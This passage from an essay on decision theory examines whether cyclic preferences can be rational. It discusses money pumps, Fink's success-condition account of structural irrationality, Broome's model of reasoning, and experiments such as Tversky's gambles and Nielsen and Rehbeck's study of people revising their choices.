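| Choice | Taste | Money | Total |
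|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of B | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| B instead of C | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| C instead of A | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so the preferences form a cycle. This happens because money is what Baumann calls non-linear, meaning that a difference of $4 matters far more than twice as much as a difference of $2. He thinks that most important decisions involve several criteria, and that most criteria are non-linear. He agrees that a cycle is irrational when only one criterion counts. For example, someone who judges fruit only by taste has made a mistake if they prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana.

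Baumann argues that Fred cannot do better, and that nobody is irrational for not doing what they can't do. He thinks the money-pump argument begs the question by assuming that Fred could avoid the cycle. An obvious objection is that Fred should first work out how good each lunch is and then compare the results, which would guarantee a consistent order. Baumann replies that nothing has a value on its own, and that we can judge how desirable an option is only by comparing it with others.

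The taste figures add up, since two gains of 0.3 make 0.6, but the money figures don't. Fred spends the same extra $4 whether he goes from pizza to saltimbocca directly or by way of spaghetti, yet it counts against the switch by 0.799 if he goes directly and by a total of only 0.002 if he goes in two steps. Someone who minds losing $4 and can see that he is about to lose it in two halves has some reason to mind each half. So it isn't clear that Fred cannot do better. Baumann could insist that each comparison stands on its own, and he does call the figures a theoretical fiction, but then they describe Fred's cycle without justifying it.

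If Fred wants his money figures to add up, he has to decide which of them to trust. If $4 is worth only 0.002 to him, he should reverse his preference for C over A, which gives the order A, B, C. If $4 is worth 0.799 to him, then $2 is worth about 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 he gains in taste at each step. In that case he should reverse his other two preferences, which gives C, B, A. Baumann's analysis shows where Fred's preferences conflict but does not determine which of them he should revise.

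*Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn, 2024) examines a different kind of case, which the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends. Bermúdez holds that we prefer outcomes only under some description, or frame, and that the same two outcomes can rank differently under different frames. Shakespeare's Macbeth can either spare King Duncan or kill him. He would rather fulfill his duty to Duncan than murder the king, but he would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. Macbeth knows that these are two descriptions of the same choice.

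Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational. Each frame brings out genuine reasons, and some of these lose their force once we step back from the frame, so an agent cannot always combine them into one overall preference. But he requires the frames to be consistent with each other and not to rest on false beliefs. He cites Macbeth's remorse after the murder as evidence that both preferences can last.

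Dohrn replies that Macbeth has conflicting desires but not conflicting preferences. He ties preference to deliberate action, so that someone who knowingly and freely does one thing rather than another does not prefer the other. On this view, Macbeth does not prefer to spare Duncan when he kills him. His remorse may come from an outweighed desire or from a later change of preference. Dohrn admits that the disagreement could become one about words only, and asks which use of "preference" is more helpful.

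His own use of "preference" is more helpful for deciding what to revise. Macbeth can keep both desires and still form a single preference by deciding which matters more. Calling both desires preferences would not help him decide whether to kill Duncan.

### Redescribing the options

A cycle may also disappear once we describe the options more fully. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, describe a traveller who eats in a different restaurant on each of three evenings:

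- Offered salmon or steak, she chooses salmon.
- Offered frog legs or salmon, she chooses frog legs.
- Offered frog legs or steak, she chooses steak.

A diner has chosen salmon over steak, steak over frog legs, and frog legs over salmon. Her choices still fit a consistent ranking of good steak, frog legs, salmon, and bad steak, from best to worst. She takes frog legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen, so she trusts the steak only when frog legs are also offered. The cycle exists only for an observer who counts every steak as the same option, so she has no reason to revise any preference.

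Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that even a tiny influence of this kind can produce a cycle. Their chooser always has a consistent ranking of three options but is unsure which of the six possible rankings is correct, because that depends on the quality of each option. The chooser assigns a probability to each ranking, and these probabilities may change slightly with the pair on offer. The theorem covers any fixed rule for turning beliefs into choices that picks the better option whenever the chooser is certain which one that is. For every such rule, some beliefs produce a cycle, however small the limit on how much the beliefs can change with the pair.

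This can happen when a chooser follows whichever order seems most likely. Suppose the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B seem almost equally likely, but seeing A and B together makes the first slightly more likely than the others, seeing B and C does the same for the second, and seeing C and A does the same for the third. The chooser then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

If beliefs do not depend on the menu, the same rule never produces a cycle. Kirchsteiger and Puppe show that, under mild further assumptions, the beliefs that lead to cycles are not just isolated exceptions, though the theorem does not imply that cycles will be common.

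These results make it risky to infer cyclic preferences from cyclic choices. But redescribing the choices is also risky, because it can explain away too much. Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite the economist Paul Anand, who showed that any intransitive behaviour can be described as transitive, and vice versa. Anand concluded that transitivity is "a matter of language, not of behaviour".

An agent could split options by the route that led to them. For example, it could prefer A− to B, but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A". It would then refuse to pay at the first offer. Gustafsson thinks this split fails his test of whether an agent may reasonably care about the difference, because the agent knows it won't keep A whatever it does at the first offer.

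Splitting options by their alternatives can also make a pump impossible to build, because nobody can offer the traveller from the Rome example a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". Gustafsson replies that the traveller may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. The exploiter can therefore offer a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home without being a coward". If the traveller's preferences still form a cycle when the options are described this way, the pump works again.

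The diner's split passes the test easily, since it is reasonable to care whether a steak is good. An observer can also check the split without assuming that her preferences are consistent. The observer tells her how good each kitchen is and offers her the three choices again. If she now chooses consistently, her preferences did not need revising. If she still chooses in a circle, the cycle can no longer be explained by what she infers from the menu.

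## Cycles as preferences that cannot all succeed

Foresight and planning matter only to an agent who faces a series of offers. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the case against cyclic preferences doesn't need a series. Suppose the department head offers Mr S. all three contracts at once and makes him choose one. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. Looking ahead or sticking to a plan can't help him, because he makes only one choice. Philosophers call this the synchronic (single-time) money pump, although Mr S. loses no money.

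Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, compares this case to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis argued that being open to such bets is a fault because it means holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, even though few people offer such bets and you can refuse them. In the same way, the department head only exposes a fault that Mr S. already has.

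### A single choice among three options

Levy thinks the old objections return in a new form, because the synchronic argument assumes that Mr S.'s preferences between pairs settle what he prefers among all three. If they don't, he may take the full professorship and have no complaint. In response to a similar worry, Gustafsson had argued that we need to know only that Mr S. would choose something, since he would prefer another option to it anyway. Levy answers that this reply still judges the choice by his preferences between pairs.

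An agent who could once escape by planning its trades can now escape by adopting a separate rule for choices among more than two options, even a rule that picks at random. Levy also thinks the agent would often have no need to escape, because preferences commonly depend on what else is available. A traveller who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home can happily go to Rome when all three are possible, because Rome then seems cultured rather than cowardly.

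A numerical case from Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, makes the same point more sharply. An agent must choose between three gambles and has no idea which of three events will happen:

| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

The agent tries to minimize its largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what it gets and the most it could have got in the same event. Between A and B, the largest regret is $5 for A and $9 for B, so it prefers A. Between B and C, it is $5 for B and $10 for C, so the agent prefers B. Between C and A, it is $6 for C and $8 for A, so the agent prefers C. These preferences form a cycle. But when all three gambles are available, the largest regrets are $8 for A, $9 for B and $10 for C, so the agent picks A by the same rule that produced the cycle.

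One could reply that this cycle isn't real, because A with B as the only alternative carries less regret than A with C as the only alternative, and so counts as a different option. Levy expects this reply, so he imagines an agent who sees no relevant difference between C-instead-of-A and C-instead-of-B, and whose preferences really are cyclic. He argues that even this agent might regard C differently when A and B are both available, and so choose A without dissatisfaction.

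This is hard to believe of the flat-hunter. The wall flat's size and commute stay the same when the garden flat is also available. If they make her rank it above the lake flat, they should still do so when she can have any of the three. Levy's objection is more convincing if a preference is only a disposition to choose one option from a particular pair.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. Piper assumes that choices reveal preferences and that nothing else determines those preferences, a view Piper attributes to Davidson and colleagues. If Mr S. takes A when A, B and C are all on offer, then A is what he most prefers. We could say that he prefers C to A only if he chose C over A on another occasion, so the cycle would involve choices made over time. Piper concludes that the older remedies of noticing the pattern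 in one's past choices and planning future ones are still relevant.

The argument depends on the assumption about choices, which Piper thinks there is good reason to reject. The argument shows how little an observer can learn from one choice. If preferences are states of mind, Mr S. can have all three at once, as Savage did when he looked at his own preferences side by side. Defenders of the synchronic argument then have to explain what is wrong with having them together. Fink's explanation in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (2023) is that they cannot all succeed.

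### Success for an agent and success for an attitude

Verbeek examines a view that McClennen called pragmatic foundationalism, on which a way of choosing is rational if and only if it brings success, which usually means reaching one's goals. The money pump argument relies on the "only if", since its case against cyclic preferences is that they make the agent do badly by its own standards.

Verbeek rejects both halves of the view. Someone who gives up a guaranteed $1 for a 10% chance of $100 has chosen sensibly even if they win nothing, and someone who wins a gamble may have been unwise to take it. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he also compares ways of choosing with ways of forming beliefs. A good method of inquiry aims at the truth but sometimes misses it, and a good method of choosing can likewise fail to make someone's life go better.

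Cyclic preferences raise a further difficulty for the view. A resolute agent who ends up with A seems to have done well if A is the best outcome, but an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best outcome. Verbeek concludes that arguments from success don't apply to such an agent. This goes slightly too far, since even this agent does badly if it ends up with A− when it could have had A. Still, success in reaching goals gives it no way to choose between A, B and C.

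Fink is concerned with whether an attitude succeeds, which doesn't always match whether the agent succeeds. In one of Verbeek's examples, a person in Stalin's Russia might be safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed, but her false beliefs would still fail as beliefs.

### What an attitude has to achieve

Fink wants to explain structural irrationality, which lies in how an agent's attitudes combine, whatever their individual merits. Attitudes are mental states directed at something, and they include beliefs, intentions and preferences. Some have a constitutive aim, which is an aim that is part of what makes them the type of attitude they are. A success condition is something that must be true for an attitude to achieve its aim.

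To find these conditions, Fink looks for two dispositions, either of which must be essential to the attitude:

- Having the attitude disposes the agent to make something true. Someone who intends to go skiing is disposed to go skiing, so the intention succeeds only if they go.
- Learning that something is false disposes the agent to drop the attitude. Someone who believes that the cat is on the mat is disposed to stop believing it on learning that the cat is elsewhere, so the belief succeeds only if it is true.

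On Fink's simple account, a set of attitudes is irrational if and only if their success conditions cannot all be true together. It is irrational to believe both that the cat is on the mat and that it isn't, because one of the beliefs must be false. The same goes for intending to ski and intending not to.

The simple account misses cases where the problem comes from an attitude the agent lacks. Suppose someone intends to go shopping and believes that they will go only if they intend to get on their bike, but has no intention of getting on it. They could go shopping and their belief could be true, but not both while they lack the intention to get on the bike. On Fink's extended account, the test is therefore whether the agent's attitudes can all succeed while the agent still has those attitudes and still lacks the missing ones.

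Fullhart and Martinez (2023) propose a very similar test in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*. They count a set of attitudes as coherent if there is a logically possible world where the agent has the same psychology and all the attitudes are satisfied. An attitude is satisfied when it fits the world in the way that attitudes of its kind should.

Cycles are irrational because of the preferences the agent has, so the simple account is enough for them. The shopper could solve the problem by adding an intention, but adding another preference to a cycle doesn't help.

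### The contradiction for comparative desires

Fink treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which can rest on several kinds of attitude, and holds that it succeeds when the attitude behind it does. One possibility is a comparative desire, in which the agent wants A more than B. Fink assumes that for every such desire there is some property F, perhaps goodness, such that the agent would be disposed to drop the desire on learning that A is not more F than B. A cycle of comparative desires then succeeds only if all of these are true:

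1. A is more F than B.
2. B is more F than C.
3. C is more F than A.

If A is more F than B, and B is more F than C, then A is more F than C, so C cannot be more F than A. This contradicts the third statement.

The derivation works only if F is the same property in all three statements. The flat-hunter bases each preference on the two features in which the preferred flat is better. If each preference aims only at the features she cites for it, all three succeed and there is no contradiction.

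By Fink's own test, the flat-hunter's preference for the lake flat aims at the better home if she would be disposed to drop it on becoming convinced that another flat is better overall, despite the lake flat's size and view. If her other preferences also pass this test, they all have the same aim, and one of them must fail. This seems likely for most people looking for a flat. It is less clear for the princess who wants to marry whichever of two princes would win a fight between them. She has no further standard in mind, and "more likely to beat the other" can be cyclic because it doesn't compare amounts of anything.

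Fullhart and Martinez assume a common standard from the start. They take a preference to involve a belief that one option is better than the other, all things considered. If no two options are equally good, there are six possible orders:

| True order, best first | Preferences that succeed | Preferences that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over B, B over C | C over A |
| B, C, A | B over C, C over A | A over B |
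| C, A, B | C over A, A over B | B over C |
| A, C, B | A over B | B over C, C over A |
| B, A, C | B over C | A over B, C over A |
| C, B, A | C over A | A over B, B over C |

Every order makes at least one preference fail. Ties don't help, because a preference between two equally good options fails too.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C, a case that was difficult for the money pump argument. If indifference involves judging two options equally good, these attitudes cannot all succeed either, and no small fee or gamble is needed to show it. But if the agent has no view on how A compares with C, its other two preferences can both succeed, because the lack of a view has no success condition that could conflict with theirs. This argument therefore supports acyclicity better than full transitivity.

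### The contradiction for conditional intentions

A preference can also be a conditional intention. The flat-hunter may intend that, if she rents either the lake flat or the garden flat, she will rent the lake flat and not the garden flat. This intention fails only if she rents the garden flat, and not if she rents the lake flat alone or neither flat. Its success condition is therefore "not B", where B is her renting the garden flat.

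Her preference for B over C succeeds only if she doesn't rent C, and her preference for C over A succeeds only if she doesn't rent A. The cycle therefore has these success conditions:

- not B
- not C
- not A

She can meet all three conditions by renting none of the flats. They become contradictory only if we add a fourth, that she rents A, B or C. Fink finds two ways to get this fourth condition. She may believe that she will rent one of the flats, and this belief succeeds only if she does. Or she may prefer renting one of them to renting none. If this preference is also a conditional intention, it amounts to a plain intention to rent one, because its condition, that she will either rent one or not, always holds.

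On the simple account, some cycles of conditional intentions are not irrational. Although Fink admits that this is a considerable drawback, it seems the right result. If she is happy where she lives and will never rent any of the three, her conditional intentions will never interfere with each other.

If she does rent one, only one of her three preferences fails, the one that ranks another flat above hers. This is the synchronic money pump again, so Levy's objection also applies. Fink sometimes limits the conditional intention to cases where A and B are the only options. On this reading, her three intentions are for three different situations, and she can carry out each one if its situation arises. Renting the lake flat when all three are available would break none of these intentions. To get a contradiction, Fink needs the intention to cover choices among more than two options too.

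Comparative desires are less vulnerable to Levy's objection, because whether the wall flat is a better home than the lake flat doesn't usually depend on whether the garden flat is available.

### What the agent must be able to detect

A person can have attitudes that cannot succeed together without being irrational. For example, someone may believe that Batman is a hero and that Bruce Wayne is not, without knowing that Batman is Bruce Wayne. Fink therefore adds three conditions for irrationality.

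The conflict must follow by logic alone. For example, someone can derive a contradiction from attitudes about Batman and Bruce Wayne only by adding that they are the same person. A cycle of comparative desires meets this condition if the transitivity of "more F than" counts as part of logic, which Fink finds plausible. If it doesn't count, the agent is irrational only if it also has an attitude that supplies the missing step, such as a belief that "more F than" is transitive. For conditional intentions, the agent must believe that one of the options has to happen, or prefer that one of them happens, because the fact that one has to happen isn't enough by itself.

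**The agent must be able to draw the inference, even if it hasn't done so.** It meets this condition if it would find the contradiction by considering its attitudes and their success conditions and using all its logical ability. Irrationality therefore depends partly on how well the agent can reason. A long cycle might be irrational for one agent but not for another who couldn't follow the chain to its end.

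**The agent must not be justified in thinking that there is no problem.** The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" is not always transitive. If someone has good grounds for this view, Fink would not call their cyclic preferences irrational, even if the view is wrong. He expects only a handful of specialists to have good enough grounds. Even so, the case against cycles depends on the claim that "better than" is transitive, which some philosophers reject for considered reasons.

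### Rival accounts of structural irrationality

The philosopher Alex Worsnip counts a set of attitudes as incoherent if anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have such attitudes. Savage's experience fits this account well, since at least one of his three preferences disappeared once he looked at them together.

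Fink objects that people can knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. Most philosophers regard this as irrational, yet some people show no sign of dropping the belief or forming the intention. Worsnip replies that the disposition to do either comes in degrees, and that the attitudes are less incoherent where it is weak.

Fink's other objection is that the account classifies too much as incoherent. Suppose you want to go skiing but have no belief about whether you want to. If you became fully aware of your desire, you would form the belief, so this combination wouldn't last either. But it isn't irrational. Fink argues in *What (in)coherence is not* that the account even makes an agent incoherent for having a single attitude.

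Fullhart and Martinez object on different grounds. People who discover that their beliefs conflict reason about which to give up, rather than simply finding one gone, because they see that the beliefs can't all be true. If awareness of the conflict explains the disposition, the disposition can't also explain what the conflict is. Fullhart and Martinez note that Worsnip makes a more modest claim in a later book, that the disposition is a test for incoherence. The test is useful, but its result is uncertain for the flat-hunter, who may consider her three preferences for a long time and feel no inclination to drop any of them.

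Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter hold that a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational if having all of them guarantees that the agent has failed to respond correctly to its reasons. For example, if you believe both that it will rain and that it won't, your evidence cannot adequately support both beliefs, so you have failed to respond correctly to that evidence.

This works less well when the agent's reasons leave it free to choose. Fink imagines someone who intends to recover from a trauma, intends not to smoke, and believes, on good evidence, that they can't recover without smoking. Their reasons permit each of these attitudes, but they are still irrational because they don't intend to smoke, which they think recovery requires.

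The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports two replies to objections of this kind. Lord and the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggest that adopting a goal can change one's reasons, so that a means that was only permitted becomes required. Kiesewetter argues that intentions one won't carry out tend to waste resources, so one has a reason not to keep such intentions.

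Cyclic preferences raise the same difficulty. The flat-hunter's reasons may permit her to prefer either flat in each pair. If so, the cycle doesn't guarantee that any of her preferences is wrong. Kiesewetter's point about waste could be extended to her, because cyclic preferences can lead her to pay for nothing. But then the case against cycles would again depend on how much the risk of exploitation matters.

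Fink's account handles permissible attitudes easily, since it depends only on whether the attitudes can succeed together. It has more difficulty with someone who believes they ought to apologise but doesn't intend to, because the belief can be true whether or not they apologise. Fink therefore adds a success condition for beliefs about what one ought to do: if the person really ought to do it, they do it. Fullhart and Martinez are more inclined to deny that the combination is incoherent. According to the encyclopedia, both moves have drawbacks, because the extra condition is controversial and the denial departs from the usual view.

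### Do preferences have aims?

A success account can reach almost any verdict if its author is free to choose the success conditions, so Fink's account largely depends on whether preferences really have the conditions that Fink gives them. The philosopher John Brunero uses constitutive aims to explain why it is incoherent to intend an end without intending the necessary means. On his account, belief aims to represent how things are, and intention aims to control action. But Fink reports, as do Fullhart and Martinez, that Brunero is sceptical about extending this explanation to cyclic preferences.

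This doubt has some merit. It is fairly clear what it means for a belief to be false or for someone not to carry out an intention. But if someone just likes tea more than coffee, it is hard to say what they could discover that would show this preference to have failed. Some followers of David Hume hold that no standard applies to desires and that reason permits any pattern of preferences. If they are right, desires don't have success conditions that could conflict. Fink explicitly sets this view aside, and Fullhart and Martinez concede that the satisfaction conditions for preference are unclear.

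Fink also allows that a preference may rest on something that is not an attitude, such as a perceptual state that makes someone choose one option over another. A cycle of such dispositions might still cost the agent money, but the account gives no reason to call it irrational. (Whether language models have attitudes with aims is a separate question.)

Fink's argument is therefore best read as conditional. If an agent's preferences are all correct or incorrect by one standard, such as which flat is the better home, then at least one preference in a cycle is mistaken. The argument applies to many important preferences, including most that people would defend with reasons. It applies to bare likings only if they too involve a judgement about which option is better.

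### What follows for revision

When three preferences judged by one standard form a cycle, at least one must be given up. Giving up any one of them removes the contradiction, because the other two can succeed together. In the table of six orders, each pair of preferences succeeds together in one order, which is also the order that results from reversing the remaining preference.

The account therefore gives no reason to drop one preference rather than another. It fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a wide-scope requirement, which forbids a combination of attitudes and can be met by changing any of them. A narrow-scope requirement would take some of the attitudes as given and restrict the rest. For example, it might forbid anyone who prefers A to B and B to C from preferring C to A. But the same rule would apply to the other two pairs of preferences, so an agent with a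 cycle would have to give up all three, although giving up one would break the cycle.

The account also does not support keeping as many preferences as possible, because preferences that can all succeed together may still all fail. Suppose the coffee drinker's preferences aim at the better cup, and the true order is C, B, A, with three lumps best and one lump worst. Dropping only the preference for C over A removes the contradiction, but it also removes the only preference that succeeded and leaves two that fail.

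The flat-hunter can also remove the conflict without giving up any of her three preferences. If they are conditional intentions, she can stop planning to rent one of these flats and look for a fourth. She could also find good grounds for thinking that "better than" is not transitive. Fink warns against using this as an easy excuse, because an unsupported belief that one's preferences are fine doesn't make them so.

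If she does give one up, what she has to work out depends on what kind of preferences they are. With conditional intentions, she can make any two of them succeed by what she does:

| Preference dropped | What the other two require | Flat she rents, if she rents one |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | not C, not A | B, the garden flat |
| B over C | not A, not B | C, the wall flat |
| C over A | not B, not C | A, the lake flat |

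She has nothing to discover about which intention is mistaken, because her choice of flat determines which one fails. Comparative desires are different if they aim at the better home. Then at least one of her three comparisons is false, whatever she decides, and she has a reason to find out which. She can do that only by thinking about the flats, for example about how much an hour's commute would bother her or whether she would really notice the view.

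## Reasoning out of a cycle, in theory and in experiments with people

Looking for a false comparison will lead the flat-hunter to revise her preferences only if reasoning can make her give one up. The philosopher John Broome doubts that reasoning alone can do this. But when experimenters show people that their choices conflict, many of them change something.

### Requirements that name a preference and requirements that don't

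A wide-scope requirement forbids the cycle as a whole but does not determine which preference to revise. Only a narrow-scope requirement would determine that, and it would need some fact that distinguishes one preference from the others, such as its being the weakest or having the poorest reasons.

Niko Kolodny, a critic of wide-scope requirements, argued in 2005 that agents must be able to satisfy a requirement of rationality by reasoning, so an agent may resolve a conflict in either direction only if it can reason in either direction. For example, someone who believes that they ought to apologise but doesn't intend to can reason from the belief to the intention. They can't reason from the mere lack of the intention to dropping the belief, because a missing intention gives them nothing to reason from. Kolodny therefore favours a narrow-scope requirement in this case, under which they must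 form the intention.

His test doesn't narrow down which preference in a cycle to revise, because any two of the preferences count against the third in the same way. But it does raise the prior question of whether an agent can reason its way out of a cycle at all.

### Broome's account of reasoning

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) explain and formalize Broome's account in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*. For Broome, rationality depends on how an agent's attitudes fit together at one time, while reasoning is something the agent does to form new attitudes from old ones. The agent brings the contents of some attitudes to mind and, following a rule that seems right to it, arrives at another attitude, a step expressed in words by "so".

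An agent can reason in this way with preferences as well as with beliefs and intentions. The flat-hunter might think, "Rather the lake flat than the garden flat, and rather the garden flat than the wall flat, so rather the lake flat than the wall flat." She is thinking about flats and doesn't need beliefs about her own preferences. Broome makes the same point about children, who can draw conclusions from their beliefs before they have the concept of a belief.

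On this account, reasoning always ends in an attitude, so a person cannot reason her way to simply lacking a preference. The flat-hunter could conclude that she ought not to prefer the wall flat to the lake flat, but that would be a new belief about her preference, and she might still have the preference.

### What the three theorems imply for a cycle

Dietrich and colleagues represent an agent by the set of all its attitudes. A reasoning rule consists of some premise attitudes and a conclusion, and if the agent has all the premises, the rule adds the conclusion. The agent applies its rules until they add nothing new. The model then shows which requirements an agent can always satisfy in this way:

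| Type of requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | Anyone with certain attitudes also has a certain further one | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Yes |
| Consistency | Nobody has all of certain attitudes together | Nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | No |
| Completeness | Everyone has at least one of certain attitudes | Everyone prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent | Only with rules that can make consistent attitudes inconsistent |

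The first theorem is about closedness requirements, which require an agent who has certain attitudes to have another as well. For any theory of rationality, some set of reasoning rules brings an agent to meet all the theory's closedness requirements and never makes a consistent agent inconsistent. This is possible because reasoning rules have the same form, in that an agent who has certain attitudes forms another.

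The second theorem is that no set of rules achieves any consistency requirement. The proof is that reasoning only adds attitudes, so an agent that starts with all the attitudes a requirement forbids together still has all of them afterwards.

Transitivity is a closedness requirement and acyclicity is a consistency requirement, so the flat-hunter can reason her way to transitive preferences but not out of her cycle. She starts with A over B, B over C, and C over A. From the first two she infers A over C, but she still prefers C to A, so she now prefers each of these two flats to the other. The same rule gives her B over A and C over B. From A over B and B over A, she then infers a preference for A over itself. She stops reasoning only when she prefers every flat to every flat, including itself, and her preferences are then transitive but still cyclic.

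She is also worse off than when she started. In the model, a rational agent intends to choose any option it ranks above all the others it thinks are available. At first she ranked no flat above both of the others, so the rule didn't apply. Now she ranks each flat above the other two, so the rule requires her to intend to rent all three. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to agents that start out consistent.

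The third theorem is about completeness. An agent could fill every gap in its preferences with a fixed rule, such as always coming to prefer A to B. But if it already prefers B to C and C to A, that rule creates a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues prove that any set of rules that achieves a completeness requirement carries this risk, as long as each attitude that would satisfy the requirement can conflict with others.

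If Kolodny is right that agents must be able to satisfy requirements by reasoning, and Broome is right about what reasoning can do, then acyclicity is not a requirement of rationality. Hardly anyone would accept the parallel conclusion that rationality doesn't require us to avoid contradictory beliefs, so one of the two views probably needs revising. Broome's seems easier to relax. A flat-hunter who says "so I was wrong about the wall flat" appears to be reasoning, even though she ends up with one fewer preference.

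Dietrich and colleagues agree that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can end in giving up an attitude, as it can in theories of belief revision. They mention that these theories sometimes let the agent choose which attitude to give up, but they set this problem aside, although it is the main one for an agent with a cycle.

### How a preference can disappear without being reasoned away

Broome thinks that where reasoning fails, "automatic processes will normally prevent you from having contradictory beliefs". This may have happened to Savage when he looked at his own cycle. Dietrich and colleagues suggest three ways reasoning could set off such a process.

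One possibility is that reasoning removes the grounds for an attitude, which then disappears by itself. The flat-hunter prefers the wall flat to the lake flat partly because it is 30 square metres larger. If she works out that she would leave the extra room empty, this preference may fade.

Another is that attitudes expire unless something renews them, and a new attitude that conflicts with an old one can prevent the renewal. Or a conclusion the agent reached consciously can displace an impression formed without thinking. Suppose the flat-hunter infers that she prefers A, the lake flat, to C, the wall flat. If this displaces her first impression that C was better, she ends up with the order A, B, C. But if she had begun with her preferences for B over C and C over A, she would have inferred B over A. This might have displaced her preference for A over B and left her with the order B, C, A.

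So in these last two cases, the flat she rents can depend on which two preferences she happens to think about first. Removing the grounds for a preference depends instead on what the flats are like. *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) argues for the related condition that, if an agent thinks some options are better than others regardless of what it prefers, its beliefs about which are better should affect how it repairs its preferences.

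### How common are real cycles?

The best-known evidence that people have cyclic preferences comes from a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The first of his five gambles offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a wheel, without numbers. Tversky expected them to overlook a difference of one chance in 24 between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference of four chances between the first and last gambles and prefer the last.

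He chose eight of 18 students because a preliminary session suggested that they might behave this way, and he asked them about each pair 20 times. Several did choose in a cycle. Since he had selected them for this tendency, the result shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

These cycles resemble the coffee drinker's. A participant who trusts the comparisons between neighbours ranks the $5.00 gamble first, although it pays the least on average, about $1.46 compared with $1.83 for the gamble ranked last. To rank the gambles by average winnings, the participant would have to reverse all four comparisons between neighbours.

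Bell, Raiffa and Tversky list several possible explanations for cyclic choices. People's preferences may change over time or vary at random, or people may weigh the features of the options differently in each comparison. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reviewed Tversky's data and later results and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Much of the data could come from people whose ranking changes but is transitive at every moment, like the chooser described earlier who draws at random from three orders.

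The dispute continues. Choice probabilities for separate pairs don't show whether anyone ever held all three preferences in a cycle at once. A more direct test is to ask the same person the whole set of questions twice and check whether the same cycle appears both times. Only a few people repeat a cycle, but some data sets contain violations of transitivity that no model of noisy transitive preferences explains.

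If people in these experiments have a stable cycle, they would have to give up a preference to remove it. If they instead move between several consistent rankings, they have no cycle at any one time and would need to settle on one ranking.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Researchers can find out whether people regard such choices as mistakes by showing them the conflict and letting them respond. MacCrimmon (1968) made an early attempt in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*. According to Mongin (2019), a study of the Allais paradox, MacCrimmon tested five rules of rational choice on business people, using problems phrased as simple financial decisions.

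One problem was a version of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break the independence rule. Roughly, this rule requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. After choosing, the participants read two prepared answers, supposedly written by other people, one defending choices that follow the rule and the other defending choices that break it. The participants then wrote which answer they agreed with and why. They repeated this procedure twice with small changes, and MacCrimmon then interviewed them in person.

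During MacCrimmon's interviews, the participants moved towards the rule. Mongin points out that an interviewer who means only to explain the problem may end up persuading people. He also objects that MacCrimmon doesn't say how many of those who moved had made their choices fit their reasons.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this kind of pressure. Their 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Coloured circles stood for lotteries with prizes of up to $30, but participants didn't know which lotteries. If they adopted the transitivity rule and picked A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A rather than C. Those who declined the rule would choose between A and C themselves. Any decision could determine what they were paid.

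As a check on whether people would accept any rule put in front of them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity gives C rather than A to someone who picks A over B and B over C, and so completes a cycle. Of the participants, 83% wanted transitivity to choose for them and 11% wanted its opposite. (Some wanted both.)

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules. Of those who had asked for transitivity, 43% violated it at least once. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with the rules they had asked for. For each conflict, participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing.

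| Response | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | Its opposite (22 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

In about two-thirds of the conflicts with transitivity, people kept the principle and changed their choices to fit it. Across all six main rules, they did this in only 47% of conflicts, so transitivity did better than most. Nobody who had asked for the opposite rule turned a consistent set of choices into a cycle to comply with it, which is good evidence that the participants weren't just obeying whichever rule was on the screen.

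The 17% who left the conflict alone did not necessarily approve of it, since some people probably just got tired. Across all the rules, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 40% at the last. This difference could easily be chance, but in another version of the experiment, where making one's own choice cost $1 and participants had more conflicts to resolve, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

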